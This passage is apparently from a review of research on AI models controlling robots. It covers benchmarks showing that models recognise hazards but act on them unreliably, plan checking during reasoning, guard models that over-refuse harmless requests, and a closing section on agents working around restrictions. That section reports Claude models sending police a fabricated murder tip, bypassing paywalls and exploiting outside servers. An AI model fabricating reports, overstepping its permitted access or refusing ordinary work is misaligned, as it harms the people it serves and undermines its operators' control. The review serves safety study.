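| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 99.5% | 81.4% |

Better planners avoid more dangers, but danger avoidance improves much less than planning. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the planning score and 4.5 to the danger avoidance score. The share of tasks a model completes safely is roughly the product of the two scores. If a model avoids half the dangers and its planning improves from 50% to 100%, it completes 50% of tasks safely instead of 25%. By this measure it looks twice as safe, but it is no better at avoiding danger and produces twice as many dangerous plans that work.

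The comparison probably understates what the larger models have learned. An empty plan triggers no danger, and the validator skips actions that don't exist, so a small model can score well by writing nonsense. Zhang and colleagues read 50 plans and agreed with every automatic label, but that doesn't show how many of the smallest models' safe plans were safe by accident. The hard tasks are ones that a panel of models had tended to fail, so the failure rates would be lower on a typical set of chores.

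Dangers such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service made up 16% of the tasks where models most easily avoided the danger, but 43% of those where they most often failed to avoid it. A sensor can detect a spill, but a robot has to infer from the situation that it shouldn't enter a hospital room while a doctor is delivering bad news. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its danger-avoidance score fell by 24 points.

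### Recognising a danger and acting on it

A model might fail to avoid a danger because it doesn't know about the danger or doesn't use what it knows. Three benchmarks from 2026 distinguish these two causes by asking models about dangers and then having the same models plan or act.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng et al., 2026) adds six kinds of hazard to 30 simulated kitchens. In one example, a phone is lying in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. The study tested eleven models in two settings. In the first, the model judged whether a scene contained a hazard. In the second, it chose the robot's next action and had to remove the hazard before continuing with the chore.

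In *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), nine models first judged whether 1,000 single actions were safe. They then planned 243 longer household tasks in scenes with 96 objects and 12 potential hazards on average. Some hazards arise during the task, like a dirty plate, and others remain afterwards, like a stove left on. Every task has at least one safe plan.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 hazardous tabletop scenes and 12 safe ones for comparison. Twelve language models controlled a simulated arm by calling ready-made motions such as "pick" and "place". In a typical hazardous scene, the robot is told to "close the microwave" while a cat is in the way of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them.

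| Test | Model | Dangers recognised when asked | Safe behaviour when planning or acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres-Fonseca and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | Removed 60.1% of hazards |
| Torres-Fonseca and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | Removed 12.3% of hazards |
| Farag and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | No hazard in 37.5% of plans |
| Farag and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | No hazard in 28.0% of plans |
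| Chang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | Refused in 72.2% of runs |
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | Refused in 56.8% of runs |
| Chang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | Refused in 8.4% of runs |

In all three tests, models recognised far more dangers than they acted on, whether the right response was to fix the hazard, plan around it or refuse. Across the twelve models in LBJ-Bench, 37.4% of hazardous runs ended in harm, 27.3% ended in a safe refusal and the rest failed for other reasons.

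Part of the gap comes from how the tests measure recognition. A model that answers "yes, dangerous" to everything gets a perfect score on dangerous cases, and Chang and colleagues tested recognition only on hazardous instructions. In the kitchens, nearly all models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes with no added hazard, and Gemini 3 Pro classified 23% of the safe single actions as unsafe. The third column therefore probably somewhat overstates how well the models recognize danger.

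Long plans also give a model more chances to overlook a hazard. If Qwen3-32B overlooked each of 12 hazards independently, at the same rate as it overlooks unsafe single actions, it would produce a hazard-free plan 36% of the time, not far from its actual 28%. The same calculation gives 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, which achieved only 37.5%, so accumulated oversights can't be the main explanation for its unsafe plans. The question about single actions included a reminder about safety, but the basic planning prompt did not. When Farag and colleagues added examples of safe plans, written guidelines and an instruction to review the plan, Gemini 3 Pro's share of hazard-free plans rose to 84.8%. The model already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the prompt determined whether it applied it.

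In LBJ-Bench too, reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Each model wrote a short comment after choosing its actions, so the comments are weak evidence of what influenced the choice. In about half of the harmful runs, they never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 usually did mention a danger, but often guarded against the wrong one. In one run, it put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby.

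Chang and colleagues also tested eight robot foundation models, which caused harm in 1% to 35% of runs. The low rates were mostly due to the models rarely being able to do what the instruction asked. One model, π0.5, caused harm in 19% of runs as released, and in 35% after the researchers trained it on harmless demonstrations with similar objects. The training had made it more capable but no better at avoiding harm. A low accident rate in an early robot of this kind is therefore poor evidence that its successor will be safe.

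### What simulated homes cannot show

In LBJ-Bench, "harm" means that objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner. The simulator does not model heat, and its objects are rigid, whereas a real cat might jump clear of the microwave door or run into its path. The models may also respond to signs that a scene is artificial. Chang and colleagues had to add a sentence saying that everything in the images was real, because the models otherwise often called the baby a doll before acting on it.

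Two of the benchmarks describe the scene in text rather than camera images. Zhang and colleagues argue that the measured failure rates are a lower bound for deployed robots, since a model that plans badly with perfect information is unlikely to do better with images. This is plausible for the planner alone, but a deployed robot may also have speed limits, monitors and people nearby who can intervene, so injuries could be much rarer than dangerous plans.

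The researchers chose scenes for their hazards, so these results are not accident rates. A model that causes harm in 37.4% of LBJ-Bench requests would do so about once in 2,700 household requests if one in a thousand were as dangerous as those in the benchmark, and about once in 27 if one in ten were. To find out which is closer, someone would have to record what people ask robots to do and in what surroundings.

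### Checking a plan while the model is still reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They may find a good plan on the way and then talk themselves out of it. In one set of elevator-scheduling problems, 84% of a model's failed answers came after it had already found a valid plan. *SafeInferCom* presents a way to catch such plans by checking them during the reasoning:

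1. The language model starts reasoning about the task. When it writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction, the program pauses it.
2. The program saves the model's state and has a temporary copy write out the plan that the reasoning implies so far.
3. VAL, the plan validator described earlier, checks that plan against a domain model.
4. If the plan is valid, the program stops the reasoning and returns the plan. If the plan breaks no rule but doesn't reach the goal yet, the model carries on from its saved state.
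5. If VAL labels the plan "unsafe", the program tells the model which step failed and why, and lets it continue.
6. If the same error turns up at three checks in a row, the program tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

For example, the model might plan to drive the hospital robot to the ward before opening the fire door. The program would report the closed door at the next pause, before the model planned the rest of the delivery. Without this help, the tested models revised only about a third of their unsafe drafts at the next check.

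The researchers used 500 standard planning problems and three sizes of one model. They compared the method with refinement, in which the model finishes its answer, gets VAL's comments and tries again, up to three rounds in all. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

| Model size (parameters) | No checking | Checks during reasoning | Refinement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
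| 14 billion | 54.8 | 78.2 | 83.2 | 90.8 |
| 32 billion | 82.8 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 98.4 |

For the middle-sized model, refinement alone did better than checks during reasoning alone, so the main reason to check during reasoning is to combine it with refinement. The combination also used less text than refinement alone. With the largest model, it cut the average time per problem from 132 seconds with no checking to 116. Checks during reasoning alone hardly changed the average, but the slowest 5% of problems took at least 357 seconds, compared with 276 without checks. On harder tasks in a simulated home, the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 20% to 59%, but it wrote more than three times as much text.

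The temporary copy can also get the plan wrong. It matched what people read in the reasoning at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints.

A bigger limitation is that "unsafe" in the standard problems mostly means a broken precondition. The checker would approve putting the knife on the table next to the child unless someone gave it the danger conditions that Zhang and colleagues hid from their models.

The checker also needs a domain model, and anyone who has one can usually run a classical planner instead. One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 500 problems. The best arguments for using a language model anyway are that it can interpret loosely worded requests and that some settings have a checker but no ready-made planner. Neither advantage matters much in a hospital with a fixed set of deliveries.

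### Safety training and guard models

Developers can instead train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, or have a separate guard model examine each request or scene. Either approach can catch dangers that no written rule covers. The usual drawback is that the robot also refuses harmless tasks.

*MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) measured this cost with pairs of similar requests, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave and putting a ceramic one in. Planners without protection refused fewer than 10% of the dangerous requests. A single model told to reason about safety first refused 85% of them, but also refused up to 40% of the harmless requests. In the guard the paper proposes, several copies of a language model debate whether a request is dangerous. A critic scores each argument for its logic and evidence, and marks down invented facts, such as a broken wire that the request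 never mentioned. The copies then revise their answers, and vote if they still disagree. The guard refused 92% of the dangerous requests, and the robot completed 73% of the harmless ones, compared with 32% when a single model reasoned about safety.

One version of the debating guard refused 93.4% of dangerous requests and 11.6% of harmless ones. If a hospital robot got 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous, a guard with those rates would catch nearly every dangerous request but also refuse about 23 harmless ones a day. The rate of wrong refusals should be lower for ordinary requests, since the harmless test requests were designed to look dangerous. Even so, staff who see 23 wrong refusals for each correct one will probably look for a way to switch the guard off.

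Reviewing a plan for hazards can have a similar drawback. In tests by Farag and colleagues, this review cut the share of tasks GPT-5-mini finished from 80% to 61%. More of its plans were free of hazards, but the share of tasks it completed safely fell from 53% to 48%.

A guard's warning also has to change what the robot does. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues had one copy of a model look for hazards and report them to another copy that chose the actions. With Qwen 3 VL 32B, the share of hazards removed rose from 20% to 33%. For misused appliances it rose from 1% to 71%, but for fire hazards it fell from 71% to 44%. The guard recognised 57% of all hazards, so many hazards it correctly reported were not removed. A guard that can block an action avoids this problem, but its false alarms also stop the robot.

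The evidence on safety training for robot foundation models is limited and discouraging. Chang and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety. It caused harm in 21% of runs, about the same as the ordinary version, and never declined to act. A debate between language models also can't protect such a robot during a fast movement. Li and colleagues point out that a correct intervention is useless if it arrives too late, so this kind of guard should run before the robot starts moving, and a faster monitor should take over afterwards. They also survey deliberate attacks on models, both during training and in use.

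### Does chatbot safety training carry over to robots?

Companies that make chatbots have spent years training them to refuse harmful requests. If that training carried over to robots, much of the work would already be done. The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that it does not, roughly as follows:

1. Chatbot safety training often fails in unusual contexts, such as very long conversations.
2. Controlling a robot is an unusual context for a chatbot.
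3. Robot foundation models differ from chatbots in design and training, so even reliable chatbot safeguards might not survive the conversion.
4. Training and testing safeguards on robots is expensive, so developers won't easily cover enough situations to fill the gap.
5. Robots therefore need safety research of their own.

The first two premises imply that a model will behave worse when controlling a robot than in conversation. The institute cites an experiment in which Claude, which refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, steered a robot to photograph confidential material and handed over the pictures. LBJ-Bench supports this across many more cases. But the two most cautious models it tested refused 72% of hazardous tasks under a prompt that never mentioned safety, and they continued to refuse when the researchers replaced the names of dangerous objects with vague descriptions. The evidence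 suggests that something in their training carries over to robots, though unreliably.

The difference in design matters more, because the demonstrations that robot foundation models learn from contain no refusals, and a model that outputs only movements can't explain that a task is dangerous. In LBJ-Bench, only one of the eight models ever stayed still in a hazardous scene. It did so in 4% of runs, and it couldn't complete any of the safe tasks either. However, the institute's own research found that concepts from the original model survive the conversion and influence the robot's behaviour. Developers might be able to use these concepts to build a new safeguard, for instance by monitoring the model's internals for signs that it has recognised a child.

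The institute also says that developers don't let language models control robots directly, because the models perform poorly, but this is becoming less true. In LBJ-Bench, the strongest language models failed for reasons other than safety in fewer than 5% of hazardous runs, while every robot foundation model failed in at least 65%. The language models could call ready-made motions, so they didn't have to solve the hardest part of the control problem. If robots keep using language models in this way, chatbot safety training becomes more relevant to robots.

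Training data is expensive to collect from physical robots, but data for planning can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues generated their tasks for about one cent each, and every task comes with a safe plan and a dangerous one that developers could use for training. Training on such text may teach a model to plan to put a knife in a drawer, but not how to carry it safely past a child.

A model that refuses in conversation may not refuse when it controls a robot, so developers have to test it on the robot. Chatbot safety research may still be useful for robots.

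### Agents that work around restrictions

Software agents already act on real websites. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported several unintended actions by its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude models also submitted visa forms during tests.

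The false tip shows a common problem with lists of prohibitions, which is that they can omit harmful actions. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to fill in forms.

The report also describes a different kind of incident, in which the agent met a barrier and found another way to its goal when it should have stopped. Some models got around restrictions to reach data that a site offered only for a fee, and some exploited flaws in outside servers. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that this happened in Anthropic's everyday internal use as well as in tests.

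Planners are also meant to find alternatives when a plan is blocked. A hospital robot should take another route if its usual corridor is blocked, but it should not climb through a window if the drug store is locked. A classical planner treats both cases the same way, as false preconditions, unless someone writes a rule to distinguish them. But it can only combine the actions listed in its domain model, and an engineer can check that climbing through windows isn't one of them. An agent that can write its own code and fill in any form has no such list. Anthropic responded by restricting what its agents could reach, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
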